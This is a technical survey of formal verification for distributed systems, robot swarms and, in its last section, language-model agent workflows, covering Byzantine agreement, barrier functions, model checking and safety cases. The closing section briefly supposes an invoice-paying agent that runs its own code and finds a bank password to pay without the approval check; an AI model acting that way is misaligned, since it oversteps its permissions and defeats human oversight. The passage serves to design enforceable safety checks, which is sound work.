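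If the sender, A, is Byzantine, it might tell B and C "north" and D "south", then send an echo of "north" to B alone. B then has three echoes of "north" and sends "ready", while C and D have only two and wait. If A then sends C a "ready" for "north", C has two "ready" messages and sends its own. D now has two as well, from B and C, and does the same. All three honest members end up with three "ready" messages and accept "north", even though A told D "south". If A instead sends nothing after its echo to B, no honest member accepts a value. No two honest members accept different values in either case.

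The thresholds work because any two groups of three among four members share at least two, and at least one of those is honest. An honest member echoes only one value, so "north" and "south" can't both collect three echoes. In general, two groups of n − t members share at least n − 2t. For that overlap always to include an honest member, n − 2t must be greater than t, so n must be greater than 3t. A member that waited for more than n − t echoes might wait forever, since t members may never send any.

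With three members, one of them Byzantine, n − t is two. If A is the Byzantine member, it can tell B "north" and C "south", then echo each value back to the member that heard it. B then has two echoes of "north" and C has two of "south". Lamport, Shostak and Pease, who introduced the Byzantine generals in 1982, proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement among 3t or fewer members when t are Byzantine and members can't sign their messages.

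### Proving agreement for every group size

Threshold automata model the message counts that occupied-state abstraction leaves out. Eichler and Jacobs (2026) explain the approach with a small voting algorithm in *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*. Every member sends its vote, 0 or 1, to all the others and accepts a value if it receives at least n − t votes for it. The required property is that no two honest members accept different values.

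The model contains only the honest members. Let f be the actual number of Byzantine members, which is at most t. They can add up to f votes for either value, so an honest member may accept 0 once n − t − f honest members have voted for it, and likewise for 1. Suppose both happen. There are only n − f honest votes in all, so

2(n − t − f) ≤ n − f, which gives n ≤ 2t + f ≤ 3t

This contradicts n > 3t, so the property holds for every group size at once.

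A program can handle larger algorithms in much the same way. The number of messages sent never goes down, so a count that has passed a threshold stays past it. If the algorithm's rules use k thresholds, the set of rules that members can apply changes at most k times in any run, however many members there are. Between those changes, the problem is linear arithmetic, and an automatic solver can search for values of n, t and f that lead to a violation.

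Eichler and Jacobs used this method on king consensus, an algorithm in which one designated member's value settles unclear votes. King consensus contains a second voting algorithm, which in turn contains the small one above. Checking the whole algorithm as one model took 41 seconds. They instead verified each part, replaced it with a single step that all members take together, and had the solver confirm that the replacement allows every outcome of the original. The final model took 0.03 seconds to check, but that excludes the earlier steps. With intermediate proofs and replacement checks included, one modular route takes about six seconds, roughly a seventh of the time for the single model. The user has to design the replacements by hand, and the method doesn't yet cover algorithms that repeat for an unlimited number of rounds.

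Bertrand, Ghorpade and Rubin (2026), in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems*, deal with that case. In these algorithms members vote again and again until they reach a decision, and a fast member may be many rounds ahead of a slow one. A model must then allow for any number of members and any number of rounds. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the verification problem is undecidable. They also prove that an equivalent model needs counters only for the newest round and one or two before it, which lets an existing model checker, nuXmv, search for a proof. It might never find one, but it did for four well-known algorithms:

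| Algorithm | Faults | Group size | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Or | Crashes | n > 2t | Agreement | 1.4 s |
| Ben-Or | Byzantine | n > 5t | Agreement | 7.0 s |
| Bracha | Byzantine | n > 3t | Agreement | 14.0 s |
| Raft leader election | Crashes | n > 2t | No two leaders at once | 1.8 s |

For the first three, they also proved that the decision respects the members' starting values. When they weakened the assumption about group size or changed a rule, nuXmv found a counterexample within seconds, which is some evidence that the models include the details that matter.

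Bertrand and colleagues proved that the members won't disagree, but they needed an added condition to prove that the members eventually decide. Without that condition, nuXmv returns a run that never ends, because Ben-Or's members toss coins when a vote is unclear and the model lets every coin fall in the most damaging way. Such a run may have probability zero, as with the toy lock's fair coin, and Bertrand and colleagues name a proof of termination with probability 1 as future work.

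### Robots with a shared record

Thresholds such as n − t also assume that every member knows n. In a Sybil attack, a robot invents extra identities so that it can cast as many votes as it likes. Strobel and colleagues tried to prevent this with a blockchain, a record of signed messages that every robot stores and extends. They first showed in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (2018) that a swarm could use such a record to identify and exclude Byzantine robots.

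In the 2020 study, simulated robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white ones. Each robot ran the software of Ethereum, a public blockchain. A smart contract, which is a program stored in the blockchain's record, collected the readings and computed the result, so a robot that reported different values to different neighbours would leave a trace. Robots out of radio range built up different versions of the record. When they met, they kept the version that had taken the most computation and resubmitted the messages missing from it. Strobel and colleagues report that this swarm reached agreement despite Byzantine robots and resisted Sybil attacks, whereas discarding outliers failed once there were more than F attackers. The record grew to 6.8 megabytes on average, which many research robots could store. Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine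 robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023) describes later experiments, with real and simulated robots, in which the swarm neutralised harmful members without human help.

The experiments cover only the attacks that the researchers programmed. The rule for choosing between versions of the record doesn't require honest robots to outnumber the attackers, but it does require them to have more computing power. A signature proves who reported a reading, not that the reading is right, so if the same glare misleads every robot's sensor, the robots will agree on a wrong reading and the record will preserve it.

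### When members fail together

The proofs hold as long as at most t members are faulty, and whether that is likely is a separate question. Take the four-member broadcast and suppose that each member is faulty 1% of the time. If faults are independent, the probability that two or more are faulty together is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

or about 0.06%. If the members are copies that all fail on the same inputs, it is 1%, about 17 times as high. The algorithm then does no better than a single member.

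Adding members helps only against independent faults. Seven members can tolerate two faulty ones, and three or more independent faults coincide about 0.003% of the time. Seven identical copies would still exceed that limit 1% of the time, because they fail together. Even a small shared cause soon accounts for most of the risk. If a tenth of each member's faults come from a cause that affects all members at once, the four-member group exceeds its limit about 0.15% of the time and the seven-member group about 0.10%, and adding more members cannot bring the rate below 0.1%.

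Bjerknes and Winfield's formula also assumes that robots fail independently. However, they suspected that the design of the battery connector made their e-pucks fail more often, and all ten robots had that connector. Identical robots share a design and a program, so a mistake in either is present in every robot. Winfield and colleagues had argued that a swarm has no common point of failure because nobody is in charge, but this rules out only a common failure of command.

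Groups of language-model agents often consist of copies of one model, as Carlini's did, and his agents all hit the same bug. Using models from different companies may add less independence than it seems to. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose independently and at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

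Matching errors damage a vote most, because identical wrong answers can reach the threshold and scattered ones rarely do. An agreement algorithm doesn't protect against them, because agents that start from the same wrong answer will agree on it even if they all follow the protocol perfectly. The 60% figure can't replace the 1% in the calculation above, because it applies only when both models are already wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. To choose n and t for such agents, a designer would have to measure how often they fail on the same inputs in the task at hand.

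## Proving that a group avoids collisions from each robot's own rule

When robots run the same program, a proof about that program holds for all of them. A proof by invariant uses this to cover the whole group without listing the group's states. It shows that a statement is true at the start and that no move the program permits can make it false, so the statement is always true.

The invariant usually has to be stronger than the safety property. Two cars a metre apart and driving at each other are not touching, but they are about to collide. A usable invariant would also require that each car has room to stop. Finding such conditions is often the hardest part of the proof.

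The alternative is to compute forward from the group's starting state, and *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* shows that this becomes much harder when that state is not known exactly. Its robots flash lights and adjust their clocks until they all flash together. For 280 robots with exactly known starting clocks, the tool confirmed in under four minutes that they synchronise. When each clock could start anywhere within a hundredth of a cycle, the tool could confirm this for two robots but not three. An invariant covers every starting state that satisfies it, so allowing a range of starting states adds no work.

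### Forming a pattern without colliding or separating

*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to robots that arrange themselves in a pattern, such as a triangle. The robots are identical, exchange no messages, and don't know their own positions or the pattern. In the simulated version, each robot knows which way is north and detects neighbours only in the eight grid squares around it. Since it always has at least one neighbour, it can be in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 local situations, whatever the size of the swarm.

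Each robot carries a list of the local situations that occur in the finished pattern, much like the pieces of a jigsaw. A robot whose situation is on the list stays where it is. Any other robot may move to a neighbouring square if the move passes two tests:

1. The robot can see that the square is empty.
2. After the move, the robot and all its former neighbours will still form a connected group.

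If only one robot moves at a time, these tests are enough for safety. The moving robot can't hit anything, because nothing else is moving and it can see where it is going. It can't split the swarm either. Its move affects only the chains of contacts that pass through it. Each of these chains runs between two of its neighbours, and the connectedness test guarantees that those two are still linked after the move. The argument doesn't depend on the number of robots, so it holds for a swarm of any size. The connectedness test also avoids the fault in the alpha algorithm, whose robots count their neighbours without checking that those neighbours are still linked to one another.

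Proving that the swarm reaches the pattern, which is a liveness property, takes more work. The swarm could get stuck in a wrong arrangement if every robot is either in a listed situation or has no safe move. Coppola and colleagues therefore use a program to search for such arrangements. If there are none, some robot can always move until the pattern is complete.

They must also rule out endless reshuffling among the same few arrangements. Their theorem sets conditions on the local situations under which some robot can always leave its neighbours without splitting them, travel round the swarm to any open square, and set other robots moving when it arrives. The swarm can then reach the pattern from any connected arrangement. Because the robots choose their moves at random and a fixed number of robots has finitely many connected arrangements, they complete the pattern with probability 1, though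 this may take a very long time. The search for wrong arrangements needs rapidly more computation as the number of robots grows, so only the safety half of the proof entirely avoids the state-space explosion.

Coppola and colleagues also simulated robots that move continuously and can start at any time, provided none of their neighbours is moving. Four robots formed a triangle in all 50 runs, and nine robots did so in 49. In the remaining run, two robots that were out of each other's range set off at about the same time and then came into range. The adjustments that followed separated two robots that linked the halves of the swarm. The proof applies only when one robot moves at a time, but a robot can't wait for others that it doesn't detect.

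These runs are weaker evidence for the liveness theorem than they seem, because they used a faster version of the rule that breaks one of the theorem's conditions. That version worked for triangles but never formed a hexagon in the grid simulations.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof written in prose can contain a gap that every reader misses. In a program called a proof assistant, a person writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small trusted component checks every step. *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues, 2021) uses the proof assistant Coq for a rescue problem. A search team walks away from its base while one drone, called the companion, flies above the team. Other drones fly out from the base to form a chain that relays messages between the base and the team. The drones must never collide,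 and the chain must never break.

A drone can detect others up to a fixed range and fly at most a distance D in each round. The drones are numbered in order of launch, starting with 0 for the companion. Each drone follows one with a lower number, and the higher-numbered drone in any pair must avoid the other. A drone moves only to places more than 2D from every lower-numbered drone it can detect. If a lower-numbered drone comes within D of it, it withdraws from the chain, for example by changing altitude.

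If drone 8 moves, it ends the round more than 2D from where drone 5 began. Drone 5 can fly only D in that time, so they end more than D apart. If drone 8 stays where it is, drone 5 can reach it only if it starts within D of it, and in that case drone 8 withdraws. The same argument works for any pair, and therefore for any number of drones.

Keeping the chain intact required a stronger invariant. A drone that withdraws can strand the one behind it, so Balabonski and colleagues gave each drone a warning light that it switches on when it might have to withdraw. The others then prefer to follow drones whose lights are off. The proof needed three extra statements, including that a drone withdraws only if its light was already on. Balabonski and colleagues developed the rule and the proof together, which is how they discovered that the detection range must exceed 7D.

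The theorem holds for any number of drones, provided they all act in step, none of them fails and the base never runs out of drones to launch. It treats drones as points, so "no collision" means only that no two are at the same point. Coq checked the proof, which covers every rule that meets a list of conditions. Balabonski and colleagues checked by hand that their sample rule meets them, and they left the software of real drones to future work.

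The short argument about drones 5 and 8 takes about 1,000 lines of Coq. The whole proof takes about 10,500 lines, while the description of the setting and the required properties takes 1,060.

Even if an AI system wrote the 10,500 lines of proof, people would still need to read the other 1,060 lines, because Coq can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it is the theorem the rescue team needs.

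### A speed limit that keeps robots apart

The drones in that proof move in rounds. For robots that move smoothly, engineers often use a control barrier function, which turns an invariant into a limit on how the robots may move. It is a function h of the robots' state that is negative in every unsafe state. In every state, the robots must also have some permitted action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the limit on how fast it shrinks tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero it may not shrink. Robots that start with h at or above zero and always choose actions that meet this condition therefore stay safe.

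Suppose two robots face each other on a line, 3 m apart, and must stay at least 1 m apart. Let h be the spare distance, which is the gap minus 1 m, so h starts at 2. Each robot limits its approach speed to half the spare distance per second, which is 1 m/s at first. Together they close the gap at a rate of at most h, so dh/dt ≥ −h. This is the condition above with α(h) = h, and solving it gives

gap ≥ 1 + 2e^(−t)

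After one second the gap is at least 1.74 m, after two seconds 1.27 m, and after five seconds 1.01 m. It always stays above 1 m. Each robot needs to measure only the gap, and doesn't have to know the other's speed or destination.

The guarantee depends on both robots following the rule. If one keeps driving at 1 m/s, the gap can fall to 1 m in 1.4 seconds. The robots must also adjust their speeds often enough. If both measure the gap once and then hold their speed for 1.5 seconds, they cover 3 m between them and collide.

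Real robots can't change speed instantly either. A fast robot may be unable to stop in time even when it is still some way from its neighbour, so h must account for speed as well as distance. With many neighbours, the limits for different pairs may conflict and leave a robot with no permitted action. It is hard to write a suitable h by hand for such cases.

### Certificates that a neural network learns

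In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to find a barrier function instead. Their graph control barrier function calculates a value of h for each robot from the neighbours within its sensing range, so the same function works for any number of robots. They proved that if such a function meets its conditions in every state, it can keep a group of any size safe. A second network controls each robot's movements.

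Zhang and colleagues trained both networks on eight simulated robots with eight obstacles and tested them on up to 1,024 robots. With 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without colliding. Eight small physical drones also swapped places safely.

Unlike the theorem, the 98% is an empirical result. The study's safety rate is the share of robots that avoid collisions throughout a run, and its success rate also requires them to reach their goals. Both are averages over 96 runs. With 1,024 robots, a 99% safety rate would mean that about ten robots collide per run, whereas a proof of safety would rule out any collision.

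The theorem applies only if the learned function meets the conditions in every state, and nobody has shown that the trained network meets them. Training penalises violations only in the states it samples, so it can miss violations between them. Zhang and colleagues also decide which states are safe by simulating only a limited number of steps ahead, so a robot that is bound to crash later can count as safe.

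The 98% figure also comes from robots with simple, linear equations of motion. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of over 55% in complex settings with nonlinear motion, which is closer to how real drones move.

### Checking for collisions in flight

Drones can also check for collisions while they fly, whatever rule is steering them. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested this outdoors with eight drones. They also surveyed 330 recent papers on swarms and groups of robots and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment.

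The drones coordinate without a central computer. Every half-second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it to the others. When a drone receives a box, it compares it with its own. If the boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers. Otherwise, the two drones can't collide during the period that both boxes cover.

This guarantee assumes that the drones' clocks agree, which GPS ensures at the start of a flight, and that measurement errors stay within set bounds (1.5 m for position). It also relies on a simple prediction from the drone's current motion, so a drone that receives a new command just after broadcasting may leave its box before the next broadcast corrects it.

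To test the system, an operator ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. Phillips and colleagues report that the drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact. But the collisions were all of one kind, and even if they were 140 independent trials, the result would be compatible with missing about one collision in 50.

The radio network was the weak point, since only about 60% of messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues calculate a 99% probability (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one of five successive messages arrives. This assumes that losses are independent, but a congested channel can lose several messages in a row. Drones brake only when they receive an overlapping box, so a drone that receives nothing keeps flying.

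Late messages are also a problem. The slowest took 2.8 seconds, which leaves only 1.2 of the four seconds for braking. Computing power was much less of a constraint. Each drone's small computer could in theory handle a swarm of almost 4,000, but the radio network would be overloaded long before the swarm reached that size.

### Model-checking a simplified copy of a learned policy

A model checker can't directly take a neural network as input, so when the robots' rule is a neural network, it can't be checked as it is. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) checked a simpler copy in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They trained simulated drones to capture three targets on a 20×20 grid. During training, the drones also learned to use 128 signals to communicate with each other.

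Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 of the networks' decisions and used them to fit a decision tree for each drone. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new cases.

They then translated the trees into a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM. A model of all five drones would have had too many states, so they calculated the collision probability for each of the ten pairs and represented the other three drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the pairs' probabilities, which was 0.3% for a run of up to 200 steps, against a limit of 1%.

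PRISM verified this probabilistic model, built from the trees and the simulation statistics, not the networks that would fly the drones. The trees and networks disagree about once in 48 decisions, and a single different move could cause a crash. Farooq and Iqbal derive a general bound on the resulting error, but for a 200-step run it allows a collision probability of up to 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

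Farooq and Iqbal therefore also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes, and the drones collided in 0.2% of them. On the three safety properties compared, the model and the networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the networks were slightly safer each time. They differed by 4.4 points on capturing all the targets. These runs are good statistical evidence about the networks, but they don't prove that the drones are safe, and they cover only drones that start at random positions like those in training.

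The margin below 1% is also less secure than Farooq and Iqbal suggest. They estimate that the probability for each pair could be wrong by up to 0.08 percentage points, and conclude that the total would still be well below the limit in the worst case. But an error of that size in every pair would raise the total from 0.3% to 1.1% for five drones, which have ten pairs, and from 0.41% to 2.09% for seven drones, which have 21. Even without errors, the sum can exceed the limit in larger groups. Ten drones have 45 pairs, which at 0.03% each add up to 1.35%.

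### Robots that stay safe by blocking one another

A rule that prevents collisions can also stop a group from doing its job. If the two robots on the line need to swap places, their speed limit keeps them from colliding, but they can never pass each other. They end up almost motionless, just over a metre apart.

The same thing happened in larger groups in tests by Zhang and colleagues. A handwritten barrier function with a strict limit was about as safe as the learned one, but many of its robots never reached their goals. More robots reached their goals with the learned function, although they also did so less often as the space filled up. Zhang and colleagues think deadlocks, in which robots block one another, are a likely cause. A method trained by rewards and penalties, without a barrier function, got nearly all its robots to their goals but had more collisions. The results at high densities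 count against Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method avoids the usual trade-off between safety and performance.

Safety has different drawbacks in the other systems. After braking, the leaderless drones that Phillips and colleagues tested hover until an operator on the ground gives the all-clear. The model that Farooq and Iqbal checked met all five of its safety limits but captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, short of the required 50%.

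Giving robots an order of priority can prevent them from blocking one another, because one robot in each pair then has to give way. Balabonski and colleagues number their drones to set this order, but a drone that gives way may have to leave the chain, and the proof holds only while the base has another drone to launch.

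## Testing one swarm by model, simulation and real robots together

A proof about a swarm applies to a model of the swarm, which may not match the robots. Phillips and colleagues developed their collision checks in a simulator that delivered every radio message without loss or delay, unlike the radios in their outdoor flights. In the first round of those flights, two of the eight identical drones had worst-case delays of 0.9 seconds or more, while the other six stayed near 0.6 seconds.

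Such differences can change what a group does. In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025), real robots often reproduced the simulated behaviours, but milling, in which the group circles a common centre, was stable over a narrower range of conditions than in simulation. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) reports that behaviours found in simulators were much less likely to work on real robots if the simulators had not been tuned to those robots.

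One response is to check the same requirement in several ways and investigate every disagreement. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) calls this corroborative verification and validation, where validation means testing whether a system does its job in the real world.

### A handover checked three ways

Webster and colleagues tried the approach on a single robot that picks up an object and hands it to a person. The robot should let go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is taking its weight. The required success rate was 95% for factory use and 60% for research.

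| Source of evidence | First success rate | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM model | almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Real robot with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 | not revised |

The first disagreement revealed errors in both the model and the simulator. In the model, the robot never dropped anything and could keep rereading its sensors for 100 seconds. In the simulator, it dropped the object in a fifth of the runs, but in a separate test the real robot dropped it only three times out of 100. Webster and colleagues then adjusted the simulator until its failure rates resembled the real ones, and put the measured rates into the model.

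The final agreement is much weaker evidence. The revised model in effect multiplies the probabilities that the pressure sensor works, the location sensor works, the grip holds and the software doesn't crash:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three numbers come from the same 100 handovers that gave the 88%, so the model could hardly have produced a different result. Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but this range shows only how closely the results match. If the trials were independent, 88 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 94%.

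Comparing the results also exposed a badly written specification. One requirement was that the robot hand over the object whenever the person is ready. The simulated robot met this requirement in all 446 runs that tested it, but the real robot failed in 10 of 98. The simulator's monitor had treated the person as ready only when the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

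Each method also covered cases that another missed. The simulated robot never came within 10 cm of the person, so those runs couldn't test the speed limit for close contact, but 90 of the real trials could. The volunteers were always ready, so only the model and the simulation could test whether the robot holds on when a person isn't ready. The software crashed in one simulated run in 500, which had not happened in the 100 real trials.

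### Five robots in a cloakroom

*A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a swarm. The peer-reviewed version, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, followed in 2025. The intended system would store and return coats at events with 50 to 10,000 people. The tested version had five robots, each 25 cm wide, in a room 3.7 m square. Each robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers, which are small platforms for goods. It then drove underneath, lifted the carrier and wandered on until it reached a delivery strip along one wall.

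The swarm had to meet three requirements:

- No robot may ever enter a red zone of 85 × 185 cm at the fire exit.
- At most one robot at a time may be in the amber zone, a 50 cm border around the red one.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it hasn't moved for over ten seconds.

Abeywickrama and colleagues examined the swarm at four levels:

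| Level | Description | Trials of 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Shares of the swarm in each state, taken from simulation data | none of its own |
| Low-fidelity simulator | Simple movement, perfect detection of objects | 1,000 |
| High-fidelity simulator | Physics, sensor noise and the code that runs on the real robots | 10 |
| Real robots | Cameras around the room record each robot's position | 5 |

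The formal model uses counts, like the foraging models described earlier. It has states for searching, picking up and dropping off, and each has a matching state for avoiding obstacles. In each step, a robot starts avoiding an obstacle with probability Pa. If it is searching and has no obstacle to avoid, it finds a carrier with probability Ps. A searching robot therefore moves to picking up with probability (1 − Pa)Ps and keeps searching with probability (1 − Pa)(1 − Ps).

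Abeywickrama and colleagues used simulation data to get the numbers for the model. They took one sample per simulated second, averaged the samples over all trials and calculated the share of robots in each state. They sorted these shares into five bands of equal width to keep the model small. They then used PRISM to calculate, for example, the probability that a robot enters the red zone within a given time, or that the share of robots dropping off carriers reaches the third band in the second half of a trial.

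PRISM returned a counterexample in which a robot is in the red zone at step 11. It also showed that the robots in the low-fidelity simulation avoided obstacles more often than they worked. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving out of each other's way without getting anything done.

For the red zone, however, the formal model seems to have added little to the simulations. In the model built from high-fidelity data, a robot was in the zone in 46 of 200 one-second steps, which matches the 46-second average in the simulator's records. A model that calculated the group's behaviour from the probabilities for a single robot could have covered cases that were not simulated, such as a larger swarm. The model's size would not have been an obstacle, since counting how many of five robots are in each of six states gives only 252 combinations.

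### Where the levels disagreed

Both simulators and the real robots violated the fire-exit requirement. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulators are accurate, because the robots could not detect the exit, and the tape on the floor was there only for the observers. The red zone covers 11.5% of the room, so if the five robots were positioned independently and uniformly at random, at least one would be inside it about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds per trial. Almost any model of robots wandering around this room would therefore predict a violation, even if it were wrong about most other things.

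The amount of time in each zone is a harder test, and here the levels differed:

| Average time per trial | High-fidelity simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

In the low-fidelity data, a robot was in the red zone for only 14 of the 200 steps. Abeywickrama and colleagues expected such differences, because the robots move at random and small inaccuracies in a simulator build up over a trial. They add that averages over many more trials might be closer, but physical trials cost too much. Chance may explain part of the gap, since there were only five real trials and ten simulated ones. But all three times were longer for the real robots, one of them four times as long, so simulated robots may also reach that corner less often than real ones do.

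The measurements also have problems. The cameras could lose track of a robot under a carrier, once for 22.8 seconds, and the study then used the nearest recorded position in place of the missing ones. The simulated times are also hard to reconcile. The study counts a robot in the red zone as being in the amber zone too, so the two amber times should add up to at least the red time, but they total 42 seconds and the red time is 46.

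Unlike Webster and colleagues, Abeywickrama and colleagues did not adjust the simulator to match the robots. They report making one change, which was to the low-fidelity simulation. Its robots originally went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for the next one. The verification engineers pointed this out, and the designers added a drop-off state. They also plan to use a Bluetooth beacon to keep robots away from the exit, improve the spacing between robots, and set random time limits on avoiding obstacles.

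### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between the model, the simulation and the real robots raises confidence only if they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Suppose simulation and trials with real robots each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault one time in a hundred. A third independent, equally reliable check would reduce this to one in a thousand. But a formal model fitted to the simulator's output will usually miss whatever the simulator misses, so the figure stays close to one in a hundred.

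Webster and colleagues likewise note that when a model checker and tests both run on one formal model, any mistake in that model affects both. They cite a team that built its simulator and formal model separately to avoid this.

Levels built separately can still share assumptions. Every level of the cloakroom study had five robots, three carriers and no people, so agreement between the levels was no evidence of how the swarm would behave when a crowd came to collect coats. The high-fidelity simulator and the real robots also share control code, which is an advantage because the simulation then tests the program that will run on the robots, including its bugs.

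A fairer test of a tuned simulator is whether it predicts the results of trials that were not used to tune it, preferably in a changed setting, such as a different room or a different number of robots. If it does, it has captured something about the robots beyond the data used to tune it.

One real robot in the red zone proves a violation, but five real trials without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%. A thousand simulated trials without a violation would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only for the simulated swarm. A claim that the real swarm is safe would therefore depend heavily on how well the simulator matches it, and the two differed by a factor of four on the amber zone.

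### From one requirement to a safety argument

Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that divides the claim "this system is acceptably safe" into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues proposed a process for building one for a swarm in *AERoS* (2023), because existing robot standards cover individual robots and not what emerges from the group. They adapted it from guidance on machine learning. It has six stages, and engineers can return to earlier ones when they find a problem:

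1. Describe the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards, such as blocked paths.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable requirements for the swarm, including limits for when some robots are faulty.
3. Decide what conditions the tests must cover and what information each robot can have.
4. Write the individual robot's rule and test whether the desired group behaviour emerges.
5. Verify that behaviour against each requirement and log the results.
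6. Test the swarm on real hardware, and record the expected differences between the tests and everyday use.

At each stage, the engineers fill in a template for one part of the argument, and the six parts together form the safety case.

To avoid blocked paths, the safety requirements specify that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area. *AERoS* recommends checking this with a probabilistic model, because such a model can show how long robots stay in each state. In the cloakroom study, the low-fidelity simulator recorded each robot's speed, and PRISM calculated the probability of a violation from those data. The high-fidelity and real trials examined only the fire exit, so the evidence for this requirement comes from one simulator and a model built from its output, without independent corroboration. The high-fidelity trials did record the robots' positions over time,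 which should be enough to tell whether a robot has moved in ten seconds, so a second check would need no new trials.

The wording also fits the hazard poorly. It lets no robot stand still in a swarm of five, because one robot is 20% of the swarm, but it lets nine stand still in a swarm of 100, and all nine could be in front of the same door. *AERoS* also requires every robot outside the delivery area to move at least every 100 seconds, but that is a long time to block an exit during a fire. The red zone in the later study addresses the hazard more directly.

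A safety engineer reviewed the requirements in *AERoS*, and the team tested all but one of the cloakroom's safety requirements in simulation. The team left a worked example of the whole process for future work, so nobody has yet shown that the six parts together make a convincing case for a real swarm.

### Hazards outside the model

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, propose ten questions that engineers should answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. The cloakroom study provides evidence on only a few of them:

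| Questions | What engineers must find out | Evidence from the cloakroom study |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Is the use of a swarm ethical and legal? | None |
| 3 | Can anyone analyse the swarm's failures? | Position records, from cameras installed for the test |
| 4 | Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? | None |
| 5–6 | Can one robot, or the swarm as a whole, physically harm people, animals or the environment? | Only indirectly, through blocked exits |
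| 7–8 | Can one robot's behaviour, or a failure of the group's, make operation unsafe? | Time in the red and amber zones, stationary robots |
| 9–10 | Can attackers hack a robot or subvert the swarm? | None |

Hunt and Hauert illustrate the questions with an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. A model checker might prove that the robots always agree on a reading. An attacker could still put a fake pollutant in the water, and the robots would then agree on a false alarm without violating the proven property.

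The operator can stop this swarm with a message that the robots pass on, so a proof that every robot will stop would have to cover both whether the message reaches each robot and whether the robot obeys it. At the 60% reception rate of the outdoor drone flights, a single broadcast to all 100 robots would miss about 40 of them. Even if losses were independent, there would still be about a 1% chance that at least one robot missed all of ten broadcasts.

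Modellers can add some of these hazards to their models, as others have done with Byzantine members and radio jammers. Other risks depend on the people around the swarm. Winfield and colleagues consider courier robots that a neighbourhood owns and shares. The robots might gather in front of a hospital entrance, a hazard like the blocked fire exit. They might also carry drugs or put delivery workers out of a job. Winfield and colleagues therefore treat verification as one step in a longer process. Before anyone designs a robot, a group that may include residents, local officials and lawyers can reject the idea. Once the swarm is running, a board with outside experts can order changes, and independent investigators examine any serious accident.

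## Checking the message protocols and workflows of language-model agents

Nobody can write out a language model's behaviour state by state, so verifiers usually assume that the model may return any answer the surrounding program accepts, and check what the program does in every case. Such a proof holds for any language model, even one that an attacker has manipulated, but it covers only what the program can enforce.

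In a simple agent that pays invoices, the language model returns "ask", "pay" or "stop" at each step. The program passes "ask" on to a person, who may approve the invoice. It carries out "pay" only if the invoice has been approved, and otherwise ignores it. The safety property "no payment without approval" then holds in every run, because the program checks for approval and the model can't alter that check. The liveness property "the agent eventually pays or stops" fails, since the model may return "ask" forever. The program can fix this by stopping the agent after ten answers. It can't guarantee that "the agent asks about the right invoice", because it has no way to determine which invoice is right. The proof of the safety property also requires every payment to go through the program. An agent that can run its own code and find the bank password could pay without going through the approval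 check.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) applies the same treatment to everything the program can't predict. It puts the model's outputs, random numbers, human decisions and clock readings into one unrestricted sequence. The sequence also includes the order in which agents make proposals, which nobody controls in a leaderless group.

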